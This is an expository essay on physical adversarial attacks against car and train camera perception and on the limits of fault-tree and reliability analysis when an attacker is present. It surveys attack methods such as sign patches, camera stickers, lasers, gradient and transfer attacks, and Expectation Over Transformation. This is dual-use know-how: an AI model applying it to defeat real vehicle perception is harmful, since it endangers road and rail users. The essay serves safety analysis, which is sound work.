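# Adversarial attacks on commercial camera systems and the limits of fault-tree and reliability analysis

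## How camera-based perception works and how it can be attacked

Camera-based perception is the chain from lens to software output that turns images into statements such as "stop sign ahead". Companies use it to read road signs, detect obstacles and watch premises, and it is now common in cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found direct evidence that at least thirteen use windscreen cameras to read signs.

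An adversarial attack is a change to the scene, the light, the camera or the image, designed to make the recognition software make mistakes. Such attacks fit badly into established safety analysis because fault trees (diagrams that trace a dangerous event down to combinations of smaller events) and reliability figures mostly start from parts that break at some rate. A patterned sticker on a stop sign can make a car's camera miss the sign even though the lens, the sensor and the software all work as specified.

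### From the stop sign to the brake

*SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review of research on vehicle cameras, divides camera-based perception, such as a car detecting a stop sign, into four layers: the physical world, the sensor, data preparation and the application.

Sunlight reflects off the red face of the sign and passes through the windscreen and one or more lenses, whose focus may be fixed or adjustable. Shadow, low sun and rain alter the light before it reaches the camera. The light then lands on a grid of light-sensitive elements, typically on a CMOS chip. These elements measure only brightness, so manufacturers cover them with a mosaic of colour filters. The common Bayer pattern repeats a block of one red, one blue and two green filters, and car cameras often use variants with clear filters in some positions. CMOS chips often read the grid line by line (a rolling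 shutter), so the camera captures the top and bottom of the sign at slightly different times.

The chip turns the readings into numbers, removes defective pixels, crops the frame, and reduces noise. Many automotive sensors also merge several exposures, so that a sign against a bright sky keeps its detail. A serial data link, often a coaxial cable, carries the result to the image signal processor (ISP). This is the hardware or software that turns raw sensor readings into the image the recognition software receives. The ISP fills in the missing colours at every pixel, reduces the number of brightness steps, adjusts colour and tone, and scales or crops the frame. Many of these steps are specific to the manufacturer. They also change during the drive, because software further down the chain sends exposure and gain settings back to the sensor.

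The recognition software is a neural network trained on labelled pictures. It outputs boxes, each with a class such as "stop sign" and a confidence score. Some designs, such as the YOLO family, find and classify objects in one pass and are fast. Others, such as Faster R-CNN, take two passes and are usually more accurate. Distance strongly affects how well both work. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed a roadside stop sign along a car's line of travel and fed the video to several detectors. One version of YOLO found the unaltered sign in every frame within 20 metres, in about 80% of frames between 20 and 25 metres, and in none beyond 40.

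Camera-based systems rarely act on a single frame. A tracking stage links detections from frame to frame, drops those that appear only briefly and fills short gaps in detection. In an automated car, a planner then chooses where to stop and a controller applies the brakes. A driver-assistance product may instead show a dashboard icon or sound a warning.

### The attacker's optimisation problem

Let *x* be the image of the stop sign, *f* the network and *y* the correct answer. The loss *L* is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is; training pushes it down. Let *S* be the set of changes δ that the attacker is able to make. The attacker then looks for

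$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

that is, for the change within reach that makes the network most wrong. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats this search as an inner maximisation, which finds a high-loss version of a given input. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer. A targeted attack aims at a particular one, for instance "speed limit 45", and in that case the attacker minimises the loss with respect to the chosen label.

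The possible attacks depend on what *S* contains. In research on digital images, *S* is usually a small region around the original image. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) defines it as all images within a distance ε of the clean one, so that a human viewer notices no change. For an attacker with a printer, *S* contains any pattern, however conspicuous, that fits inside an area of the sign that a sticker can cover.

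An attacker who has the network's internals can search efficiently. The gradient gives the effect of each pixel on the loss, and the attacker shifts every pixel a little in the harmful direction. The fast gradient sign method does this once. Projected gradient descent repeats it in small steps and pulls the result back into *S* after each one. Researchers have not agreed on why such small shifts have such large effects. One explanation is that an image has many thousands of pixels, and tiny changes that all push the same way add up. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a simple classifier in which a change of 0.5 to each input value raises the probability of a class from 12% to 82%. Another explanation is that the training data cover too few of the features a class can have.

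An adversarial change computed for one image usually fails on the street. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) describe the obstacles to attacking a road sign in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. The distance and angle between the camera and the sign vary as the car moves, and so do light and weather. The attacker can alter the sign but not its background. The change must be strong enough for the camera's sensor to register it, and printers reproduce only some colours, and those imperfectly.

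The standard method is to build the variation into the search. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) call their version Expectation Over Transformation in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. The attacker optimises the average loss over many copies of an image, randomly rotated, rescaled, brightened or darkened, and with noise added, instead of the loss on one image. Each step of the search draws new transformations and follows the average gradient. A wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object. Eykholt and colleagues added real photographs of the sign at different distances, angles and light levels, because synthetic transformations may miss physical effects. They also added a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and a mask that confines the pattern to shapes resembling graffiti. The pattern is plainly visible, but most passers-by would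 take it for vandalism.

This matters for any argument that relies on the camera seeing the same object repeatedly. In ordinary driving, glare or an awkward angle may spoil one frame and be gone a moment later, but the attacker has searched for a pattern that keeps working through such changes in lighting and viewing angle.

### What attackers know and where they can act

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the parameters. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers study the case mainly to learn how a system performs against the worst possible adversary. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the internals but may be able to submit inputs and observe outputs. If the system returns confidence scores,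 the attacker can use them to estimate the gradient. If it returns only a label, the attacker can still search for the inputs at which the label changes. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Submitting that many to an online image service takes little effort, but testing a car could require printing a new sign and driving past it again for each physical query, with only a dashboard icon as output.

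Attackers who cannot query the target model can use a transfer attack. They train or download a substitute network, run the white-box search on it, and print the result for use against the target, whose internals they do not know. This sometimes works because networks trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between classes. The success rate depends on the target's vulnerability and the substitute's complexity. NIST treats transfer as a black-box method, while Guesmi and colleagues call it "grey-box".

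Researchers disagree about how much a real attacker could know about a car camera. Eykholt and colleagues justified their white-box experiments partly by arguing that an attacker could reverse-engineer a close approximation of the vehicle's model. Seven years later, Wang, Xie and colleagues judged that no effective general method existed for doing this with commercial sign recognition, and they treated transferring attacks from other models as the realistic case. The later view is based on closer knowledge of commercial products, but an analyst should not count on a model staying secret for the lifetime of a car.

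The attacker also needs a place to act, and each stage of the chain offers one.

- In the scene, the attacker can print a sign, attach a patch (a printed pattern placed in the scene to cause a recognition error), project an image, or point a laser at a traffic light.
- At the optics, *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker that goes on the camera, so that the attacker need not touch each object to be misread. Sound can disturb the movable lenses of cameras with variable focus.
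- At the sensor electronics, strong light saturates the chip, controlled light exploits the rolling shutter to draw stripes across the image, and electromagnetic interference distorts the output of some sensor types.
- On the data link, an attacker with access to the connection between camera and processor can inject manipulated image data.

The ISP can also be attacked, though researchers have studied this less. Kühr and colleagues reviewed 42 security papers and assigned 14 to the physical world, 15 to the sensor layer, 8 to the application software and only 5 to data preparation, which includes the ISP. They found none that explicitly targeted the processing steps on the sensor chip itself. These counts reflect how much researchers have studied each stage and are not evidence that the less-studied stages are secure.

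### Success in one frame and success in the system

A hiding attack makes the system miss a real object, and an appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there. For either attack, frame-level success is the share of images in which it works. System-level success means that the whole product gives the wrong output when it matters, as when a car runs a stop line or brakes for a sign that does not exist.

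An attack can defeat a detector in most frames without changing whether the car stops. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested five combinations of published hiding attack and detector on printed stop signs, at distances from 4 to 45 metres. The most effective had a frame-level success rate of 71%. But when they fed the measured detection rates into a driving simulator with a tracker, a planner and a controller, the simulated car never crossed the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

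Part of the explanation is that the detector, an older version of YOLO, missed the untouched sign almost as often. It could not detect that sign beyond 20 metres either, and the published detection rates for it, averaged in the same way as the 71%, give a miss rate of 66%. The rest of the explanation is timing. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to brake, and the system was always tracking the sign before the car came that close.

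The simulation dropped detections at random within each stretch of road, but real misses probably come in runs, which are harder for a tracker to bridge. The result also does not show that tracking is a defence, because the violation rate rose by around 70% when the same researchers redesigned the attacks around the car's braking behaviour and the apparent size of the sign.

Wang, Xie and colleagues inferred from the behaviour of cars on sale that commercial sign-recognition systems commonly store a detected sign and its position until the car has passed it, whereas an ordinary tracker typically holds a detection for less than three seconds. One detection is enough for these systems to store a sign, so a hiding attack must work at every moment when they could detect it, while an appearing attack needs to work only once.

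The effect is large even in a simplified calculation with twenty independent detection moments. A hiding attack must work every time, so one that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds overall with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An appearing attack needs to work only once, so one that works just 10% of the time at each moment succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Wang, Xie and colleagues derived measures that account for the memory and applied them to earlier work. Some attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even with full access to the model. Frame-level figures are therefore a poor input for safety calculations, because for such products they overstate the danger from hiding attacks and understate the danger from appearing ones.

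### Faults, insufficiencies and attacks

Safety engineers distinguish between a fault, a failure and a hazard when a camera does not read the stop sign. The entry *Fault* (2025) in the CCAM Taxonomy, a glossary for automated driving, follows the automotive standard ISO 26262 in defining a fault as an abnormal condition in hardware or software that can cause a failure. A cracked lens is a fault. A failure is the resulting loss of intended behaviour, such as when the camera no longer reads signs it used to read. A hazard is a potential source of harm at the level of the vehicle, such as a car that does not slow down for the junction.

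Safety standards require more rigour when the risk is greater. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the first part of ISO 26262, adapts this scheme to cars with automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding.

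Now suppose the lens is intact, but the training pictures contained no stop signs of the local design, so the network never learned the sign. This is a functional insufficiency, a limit of performance or specification that leads to a hazard although nothing is broken. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases. ISO (2022) acknowledges that one could interpret them as systematic faults, meaning faults built in by design, but keeps them separate because they call for different measures.

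Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards, and security is protection against people who cause harm on purpose. A patch on the stop sign is a problem for both. It is a safety problem because it works through the network's lack of robustness to variations in its input, which ISO lists among the causes of hazardous behaviour in fault-free systems. It is also a security problem because someone put it there deliberately. ISO excludes cybersecurity threats from ISO 21448 and assigns attacks on "vehicle security vulnerabilities" to ISO/SAE 21434. Whether a sticker on a public road sign exploits a vulnerability of the vehicle is debatable, since the attacker never touches the car.

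## What fault trees and reliability figures assume

Ruijters and Stoelinga, in *Fault Tree Analysis*, trace fault trees to Bell Labs, where engineers used them in the 1960s to analyse a ballistic missile. Engineers later applied them to power stations, aircraft and industrial machines. A finished tree yields a list of the combinations of events that lead to the accident being studied, usually with a probability attached. Both rest on assumptions that suit brakes and power supplies fairly well, but suit a camera much less well when someone is trying to fool it.

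### Building and calculating a fault tree

For example, a car might have two camera channels, each with its own camera and recognition software. Either channel can request braking. The top event of the fault tree is "the car does not brake for an obstacle ahead".

The analyst first looks for the immediate causes. Either the brakes do not respond to a request, or no request reaches them. One of these is enough, so an OR gate joins them. No request reaches the brakes only if neither channel sends one, so an AND gate joins the channels. A channel sends no request if it misses the obstacle or if the power supply that both channels share has failed, so another OR gate goes under each channel.

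The analyst could go on to lenses, chips and cables, but NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) advises against going deeper than the data allow. A valve, for example, has over a hundred parts, but failure data for them are scarce or missing. The events at which the analyst stops are called basic events. This tree has four: the brakes do not respond, the power supply fails, channel 1 misses the obstacle, and channel 2 misses it.

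A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any event would leave a set that no longer causes the top event. The example has three minimal cut sets: brake failure alone, power supply failure alone, and the two misses together. Analysts worry most about cut sets with a single event, because that event alone can cause the accident.

To get a probability, the analyst works upward through the gates. For independent inputs with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

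$$P_{\text{AND}} = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n, \qquad P_{\text{OR}} = 1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that in any one encounter with an obstacle the brakes have a one-in-a-million chance of failing to respond, the power supply has the same chance of being dead, and each channel has a one-in-1,000 chance of missing the obstacle. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same obstacle once in a million encounters. Because these events are so rare, the analyst can add the probabilities of the minimal cut sets, which gives about three in a million.

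If an analyst calculated a total for each channel and then multiplied the totals, the result would be about two in a million, which is wrong because it treats the shared power supply as two supplies that must fail together. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the extreme example of an AND gate whose two inputs are the same event, with probability 0.1. The correct answer is 0.1, but multiplication gives 0.01. Fault-tree software can avoid this error, but only for dependences the analyst has included in the tree.

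A tree also covers only its own top event. If that event is "the car brakes for an obstacle that is not there", an OR gate replaces the AND gate, because either channel can cause the accident on its own. Two channels that each raise a false alarm once in 1,000 encounters then raise one about twice in 1,000 between them. NASA shows the same reversal with two valves in a pipe, where one closed valve stops the flow but an unwanted flow needs both valves open. The second camera in this car therefore makes a hiding attack harder and an appearing attack easier.

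### Failure modes and failure rates

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. The analyst takes each part in turn, lists the ways it can fail, and traces each failure to its effect on the system. One entry might record that a cracked lens blurs the image, causing the system to miss distant obstacles. An extended version, FMECA, ranks the entries by criticality.

FMEA is useful for checking whether a fault tree has left out a cause, but it cannot replace the tree. NASA warns engineers against building a fault tree by joining FMEAs together, because the entries do not show how causes combine. For example, the entry for the left camera may end with "right camera takes over" and the entry for the right camera with "left camera takes over", while no entry covers the loss of both.

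The probabilities come mostly from experience with many copies of a part. If a part fails at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability that it has failed by time *t* is

$$P(t) = 1-e^{-\lambda t}$$

Engineers often quote λ in FIT, where one FIT is one failure per billion hours. Dai and Kantarci (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, allow a self-driving car 100 FIT for collisions, or a probability of 0.001 over 10,000 hours of operation. Real parts do not fail at exactly constant rates, but assuming a constant rate is often accurate enough. The engineer does not need to know why any particular camera will fail, as long as new cameras resemble earlier ones and work in similar conditions.

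### Errors without a broken part

Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that FMEA and fault trees are unsuitable for systems built on machine learning. These techniques come from hardware safety and rely on measurements of random failures, such as radiation damage to a component. Software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause that can be removed only by changing the design or its documentation. A recognition network does not wear out, and identical copies of it give the same answer when tested on the same picture.

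Molloy and McDermid (2022) observe in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* that total failure of a visual sensor is now fairly rare. But even when the sensor works, the network that processes its output can mistake an obstacle for free road, and the software that plans the car's path has no other information about the surroundings to check for the error. An FMEA that lists only dead sensors and cracked lenses would miss this. Molloy and McDermid consider the established methods poorly suited to perception systems, but they adapt one of them rather than create a new method.

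The rules for drawing fault trees do not require a broken part. NASA allows human errors and software errors as basic events. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's manual, uses "fault" more broadly than ISO 26262 does. In a "command fault", a component works properly but at the wrong time or in the wrong place, usually because of a wrong signal from elsewhere. A brake controller that does nothing because the network has wrongly classified the road as empty fits this category well.

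Another fault-tree rule requires the analyst to assume that a component works normally if its normal operation would pass a problem on. When analyzing an attack, the analyst therefore cannot count on a camera fault to blur the attacker's patch, and must assume that a sharp image of it reaches the network.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, says that such an event can have a probability. Pai enters the insufficient performance of a sign-detecting network as a basic event in an aircraft fault tree, and acknowledges that this departs from convention. Pai reasons that images arrive with certain frequencies, so errors do too, even though a trained network always gives the same answer to the same image.

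This answers Khlaaf's objection for ordinary use. However, the resulting number depends as much on the signs, weather and traffic the network is exposed to as on the network itself, so it is not a property of the network in the way that a failure rate is a property of a power supply.

### Operational error and worst-case error

Let *x* be an input, such as the view of an obstacle in a certain light, and let *p*(*x*) be its probability in the operational distribution, that is, how often this kind of input occurs in ordinary use. Let *e*(*x*) be 1 if the system gives the wrong answer to *x* and 0 if it gives the right one. The operational error probability is then

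$$P_{\text{op}} = \sum_x e(x)\,p(x)$$

Pai uses this definition for the failure probability of a network. Suppose that a network always errs in heavy snow and never otherwise, and that one encounter in 1,000 happens in heavy snow. Its error probability is 0.001. If the owner moves to a region where one encounter in 20 happens in heavy snow, the probability rises to 0.05, even though the network has not changed. Pai accepts that the miss rate is constant only while the distribution of inputs is stable.

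An attacker does not draw inputs from the operational distribution. With *S* again the set of changes δ within the attacker's reach, let *e*(*x*, δ) be 1 if the system errs on the changed input. The worst-case error probability is

$$P_{\text{wc}} = \sum_x \Big[\max_{\delta \in S} e(x,\delta)\Big]\,p(x)$$

Because *P*wc takes a maximum, a change that would cause an error counts in full even if nobody has ever made it. *P*wc is never smaller than *P*op, since attackers can also leave the scene alone. It is the error rate that would result if an attacker limited to *S* were present at every encounter and found a change that works whenever one exists. Actual risk under attack is lower, by an amount that depends on how many attackers there are and how good they are, so *P*wc is not a forecast of accidents.

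Companies usually support reliability claims by testing. If the true error probability is *p*, the chance of *n* independent encounters without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Three million encounters without an error support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the operational error probability is at most about one in a million, provided the encounters are independent and come from the operational distribution. Successive video frames of one obstacle do not count as separate trials because they are correlated, as Pai concedes.

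The same three million encounters put no upper bound on *P*wc. A network could answer every ordinary image correctly and fail on any image that contains one particular printed pattern. It would pass every ordinary test, however long, with *P*op at or near zero. If attackers can print the pattern and place it in any scene, *P*wc is 1. The test evaluated the system at *x*, but *P*wc depends on how the system responds to *x* with a change that nobody made during the test.

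A tester could instead search for a harmful change at every encounter. Each success would prove a weakness, but a failed search would not rule one out, because an attacker with a better search method might still find a harmful change.

The gap also affects predictions from past use. Suppose the pattern is on a few advertisements by chance and appears in one encounter in ten million. There is a 74% chance that three million test encounters will not include it. In that case, the test gives the bound of one in a million, which is correct because the true rate is one in ten million. Later someone posts the pattern online, and it starts to appear in one encounter in 10,000. The error rate is now a hundred times the bound, although the network has not changed and the test was done properly.

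Pai leaves this case out of the calculation, explicitly assuming that the processing ahead of the network introduces no adversarial transformations. Pai defers robustness to future work and suggests reserving part of the permitted error for robustness failures, measured for instance by the relative frequency of abnormal inputs that cause failures. This would work for dirt, glare and odd viewing angles, but not well for attacks, because an attacker can suddenly change how often an abnormal input occurs.

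### Two channels and one attacker

Redundancy is the usual protection against part failures, but its benefit depends heavily on those failures being independent. Dai and Kantarci's fault tree for a self-driving car includes five sensors (camera, lidar, radar, satellite positioning and a motion sensor) joined by an AND gate, so sensor failure leads to a collision only if all five fail. Their listed failure rates lie between 5.67 and 6.87 FIT. Over 10,000 hours, multiplying the five failure probabilities gives roughly 10⁻²¹, which is effectively zero. Fog that blinds the camera and lidar together would invalidate this calculation, because the multiplication assumes independent failures. The tree does include weather, but as a separate basic event.

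The two-channel car makes it possible to follow the effect of an attacker in numbers. All the figures that follow are illustrative. Each channel misses an obstacle once in 1,000 encounters, and if the misses are independent, both channels miss it once in a million. Now let an attacker be present in one encounter in 10,000, and let the attack fool both channels 30% of the time. With *a* for the attacker's frequency, *s* for the joint success rate and *p* for the ordinary miss rate of one channel, the probability that both channels miss is approximately

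$$P_{\text{both}} \approx (1-a)\,p^2 + a\,s$$

The attack adds 30 joint misses per million encounters to the one expected from ordinary misses, for a total of 31 in a million. An attacker present in only 0.01% of encounters has therefore raised the joint miss rate about thirtyfold. This increase would not have been detectable from the two channels' individual records, because the attack adds only 0.03 in 1,000 to the miss rate of each.

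The result depends almost entirely on the two numbers that are hardest to know. The table gives the joint miss rate per million encounters.

| Attacker present in | Both fooled 1% of the time | Both fooled 30% of the time | Both fooled 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 encounters | 1.01 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 1 in 100,000 encounters | 1.1 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 encounters | 2 | 31 | 91 |
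| 1 in 1,000 encounters | 11 | 301 | 901 |

In the top row, the attacker hardly matters, and the independent estimate is accurate to within a factor of two. In the bottom right corner, it is wrong by a factor of about 900. The dividing line is where *a* times *s* equals one in a million. Attacker frequencies are rough estimates at best, and Ruijters and Stoelinga caution that a calculated reliability may not be useful if small changes in such estimates shift it a lot.

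An average also doesn't show where the risk is concentrated. One patch at a busy junction may account for most of the attacked encounters in a city. Cars that pass that junction face a joint miss rate of 30% and cars everywhere else face one in a million, so the average of 31 in a million is wrong for both groups.

Designers can influence the joint success rate *s*. Two cameras of the same type running the same network will probably fail together when exposed to the same patch. A second network trained on other data may help, but a transfer attack may still fool it. Radar does not detect printed patterns, so it is a much better second sensor against a patch attack on the camera. Radar has its own weaknesses, though, and the AND gate is justified only to the extent that one attacker cannot exploit both sensors at once.

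### Common causes and the beta factor

Fault-tree analysts have known for decades that redundant parts do not fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several redundant parts fail. NASA lists design flaws, installation errors, maintenance errors and harsh environments as typical causes, and gives the example of check valves that were installed backwards and not tested afterwards. NASA warns in its handbook that leaving out such causes can lead analysts to seriously underestimate the probability of the top event. An analyst can easily include a common cause in the tree by adding it as a basic event and connecting it to every part it affects. Finding the causes is harder, and Ruijters and Stoelinga describe that step as informal and dependent on expert insight.

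A common shortcut for the number is the beta factor. The analyst assumes that a share β of each channel's failures also strikes the other channel, and that the rest are independent:

$$P_{\text{both}} \approx \beta p + \big[(1-\beta)\,p\big]^2$$

With *p* at one in 1,000 and β at 10%, the two channels fail together about 101 times in a million. An analyst who made this allowance for fog, low sun and shared training data would already have a more pessimistic figure than the 31 in a million of the attack example. A β of 3% gives the same figure as the attack. The criticism that fault trees treat redundant cameras as independent therefore applies to careless analysis, since the method itself offers a correction.

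The two formulas agree at that point but diverge as each channel's miss rate falls. Suppose the designers improve the software until each channel misses only one obstacle in 10,000. With β fixed at 3%, the predicted joint rate falls from 31 to about 3 in a million, because common-cause failures are a fixed share of a smaller total. With the attacker included, it falls only to about 30 in a million, because better performance on ordinary roads does not by itself lower *a* or *s*. A beta factor that happened to cover the attack in the old design would now understate the joint rate by a factor of ten.

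The two quantities also rest on different evidence. Engineers can estimate β from past failures of similar equipment, or by judging how far the channels share a design and location. Past failures will include few attacks if few people had the means or motive at the time.

### Entering an attack in the tree

An analyst can draw an attack as a basic event. Vesely and colleagues suggested in 1981 that an analysis of the loss of a submarine might separate "failure under hostile attack" from routine operation. Their notation also includes the INHIBIT gate, which passes an event upward only if a stated condition holds. The condition can be given a probability, the share of cases in which the event has its effect. In the braking example, the event would be "an attacker alters the scene", with a probability of one in 10,000, and the condition would be "the change fools both channels", with a probability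 of 30%. This adds a fourth minimal cut set to the tree and raises the probability of the top event from three to 33 in a million.

The first difficulty is listing the attack as an event. Both handbooks state that a fault tree contains only the causes that the analyst considers realistic or credible. An analyst who doesn't know that flickering light can draw stripes across a rolling-shutter image will not include it. A catch-all event called "attack on the camera" nominally covers such omissions, but it combines stickers, lasers and manipulated data links, which differ in cost, success rate and the channels they affect.

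Dai and Kantarci's fault tree includes a catch-all basic event, "cyberattack", with a rate of 5.28 FIT, or about one attack in 190 million hours of driving. This rate does not measure how often attacks happen, because Dai and Kantarci assigned the starting rates of all basic events at random, within the overall limit of 100 FIT, and then updated them with a Bayesian calculation. They intended the results as targets for designers. That makes sense for a camera or a brake, because an engineer can select a better part, but an engineer cannot specify how often people attack.

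Another problem is that the tree treats a cyberattack as a direct cause of a collision and "failure to detect existing objects" as a separate basic event with its own rate. A patch attack belongs to both, because it makes the neural network miss an object. Dai and Kantarci also convert their tree into a Bayesian network, which can represent such dependence. But they keep the same gates and probabilities, and the Bayesian network gives the same collision probability as the tree, 0.001.

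A better analyst could correct these omissions and poor choices, but an attacker who reacts to the design is a more basic problem. If half of the attackers in the earlier example use stickers and half use lasers, each with a 30% success rate, then stickers and lasers each contribute 15 in a million. When the designers find a complete defence against stickers, the analyst sets that event to zero in the tree, and the calculated contribution of attacks falls from 30 in a million to 15. If all the sticker users switch to lasers, however, the actual contribution remains 30 in a million.

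Probably not all of them would switch, because a laser costs more than a sticker and takes more skill, so the true figure lies between 15 and 30. A standard fault tree cannot narrow that range, because the analyst fixes the probability of each basic event before the calculation, and here the probability of one event depends on what the designers did about another. An analyst can redraw the tree with new numbers after each design change, but has to predict how attackers will respond by some other method. Engineers use the list of minimal cut sets to find the weakest point, and an attacker could use it the same way.

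The worst-case error probability has no natural place in the tree either. A basic event happens with a certain probability, but the existence of a harmful change for 80% of all scenes is a fact about the network. It becomes an event only when somebody finds such a change and uses it. The worst-case probability can serve as an upper limit on the probability of the INHIBIT gate's condition, provided that *S* covers everything the attacker can do.

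An analyst can still use the arithmetic to calculate how rare attackers must be for the car to meet a safety target. Suppose that both channels may miss an obstacle together at most ten times in a million encounters, and that ordinary misses account for one of the ten. If attacks defeat both channels 30% of the time, attackers can be present in at most about 30 encounters in a million, or one in 33,000. Experiments can help to establish the 30%, but camera testing cannot show whether attackers will stay that rare for as long as the car is on the road, because that depends on what people do.

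## What published safety analyses of camera systems include and omit

The rules of fault trees allow an analyst to enter an attack as a basic event. Companies rarely publish their safety analyses, so it is hard to find out whether analysts of camera systems do this. Most of the published analyses come from universities, public research bodies and consultancies. A handful of papers cannot establish what manufacturers do in private, but they show which causes competent analysts listed, and which they set aside, when writing for readers who could check their work.

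### Six channels on a freight train

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, calculated the risk of a camera system that looks for obstacles on the track ahead of an uncrewed freight train travelling at up to 120 km/h. The top event in their fault tree is the system reporting no obstacle when there is one. They allow this at most once in ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour), the rate associated with SIL 3. They consider that sufficient because a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train.

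The basic unit is a module with two channels, each with its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses image processing without machine learning. A voter reports an obstacle if either channel does, and signals an error if the two disagree for long.

The fault tree includes temporary and permanent hardware faults, weather that spoils the images, and obstacles that the recognition software fails to detect. Gleirscher and colleagues require developers to follow the rules for SIL 4, so they leave out ordinary programming errors. Undetected obstacles are a functional insufficiency, so the analysis covers more than broken parts. Under the railway standard EN 50129, redundancy counts only as an argument against random hardware faults. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore propose certifying the system under ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for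 autonomous products that accounts for errors from imperfect machine learning.

They conclude from the literature that neither kind of channel currently misses fewer than 2% of obstacles, and they calculate with 4%. Two independent channels then miss the same obstacle with probability 0.04², or 0.0016. With two obstacles or spells of degraded images a day, one module would fail about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. (They print 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not follow from their formula, but either figure is hundreds of times too high.) They therefore install three modules, with differently trained networks and different conventional software, and brake the train unless all three agree that the track is clear. The hazard rate becomes

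$$\frac{2}{24}\times 0.0016^3 \approx 3.4\times 10^{-10}\ \text{per hour}$$

which is almost 300 times better than the target. They conclude that such a system is already certifiable with cameras as its only sensors, and that radar and lidar could lower the rate further.

The calculation depends almost entirely on the six channels failing independently. At two obstacles a day, the target allows all six to miss the same obstacle about 1.2 times per million obstacles. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles, the system fails the target if more than about 3 in 100,000 of the obstacles one channel misses are also missed by all five others.

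Gleirscher and colleagues give reasons for treating the channels as independent in both hardware and software. For the hardware, they rely on physical separation. Bad weather can still affect all the cameras, but they expect at least one channel in each module to detect that its images show only noise or no shapes, and the train then makes an emergency stop. For the software, they propose a statistical test. Testers run both channels on the same images, and an existing algorithm marks the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer. The testers then apply a χ² test, a standard check for whether two variables are related, to the two sets of marked pixels. If the sets are related, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. If they are not, the researchers conclude that the channels also miss obstacles independently.

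This test has weaknesses even without an attacker, because it compares which pixels the channels rely on rather than when they make errors. Two channels that both recognise a fallen tree should rely on pixels of that tree, so good channels could fail the test. Channels that pass it could still miss the same obstacles.

Experiments with other software also suggest caution. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) reviews experiments in which different developers wrote programs for the same task. On average, this diversity lowered the probability of failure by a factor of ten to a hundred. That is usually much less than it would be if the programs failed independently, and one explanation is that some inputs are difficult for everyone. In the train calculation, the second channel in each module lowers the probability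 of failure by a factor of 25, which is within that range. The two further modules lower it by another factor of nearly 400,000, which is far outside the range, though experiments with small sets of programs are only a rough guide to six channels.

Retraining a classifier that has failed a test can introduce new errors. In an experiment on network traffic by Bloomfield and colleagues, further training raised a classifier's accuracy from 97.7% to 99%, but the classifier then misclassified 784 cases that it had previously got right. If a second channel also fails on such cases, both channels now fail together, even though the retrained classifier is more accurate on average.

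Gleirscher and colleagues mention adversarial examples only in their conclusion. They use the term for pairs of images that look alike to a person but of which the network recognises only one, such as images of two similar vehicles on a level crossing. They advise developers to search for such pairs before the main tests, to avoid repeating the tests after retraining. The paper does not describe anyone making such images on purpose, and its fault tree and calculation do not include an attacker.

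Their main test for undetected kinds of obstacle would not find an attack either, because it draws its images from an existing database, which would not contain a pattern designed after the test. They first sort the images that the network recognises into classes, so that any image in a class can change gradually into any other without changing the network's answer. Testers then draw obstacle pictures at random from a large database until every known class has come up, and continue until an unknown class of a given frequency would very probably have come up too. This is an efficient way to look for a gap in the training, since plain random sampling would need about 10¹³ images to support an error probability of 10⁻¹².

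Some attacks would still end safely. If someone painted over all the lenses, the images would contain no shapes, and the fog check would probably stop the train. An attack that makes a false obstacle appear is outside the fault tree, because the tree's top event is a missed obstacle. The design makes this attack easier, since a false alarm in any one of the six channels brakes the train. A patch that hides an obstacle causes an event that the tree includes, a failure to detect the obstacle, but the 4% figure describes ordinary obstacles and the multiplication assumes that the six misses are independent.

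Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that cameras alone are enough, and they make no exception for attacks. They limit the result to specific applications, describe their assumptions as "not unreasonable", and never claim to cover attacks.

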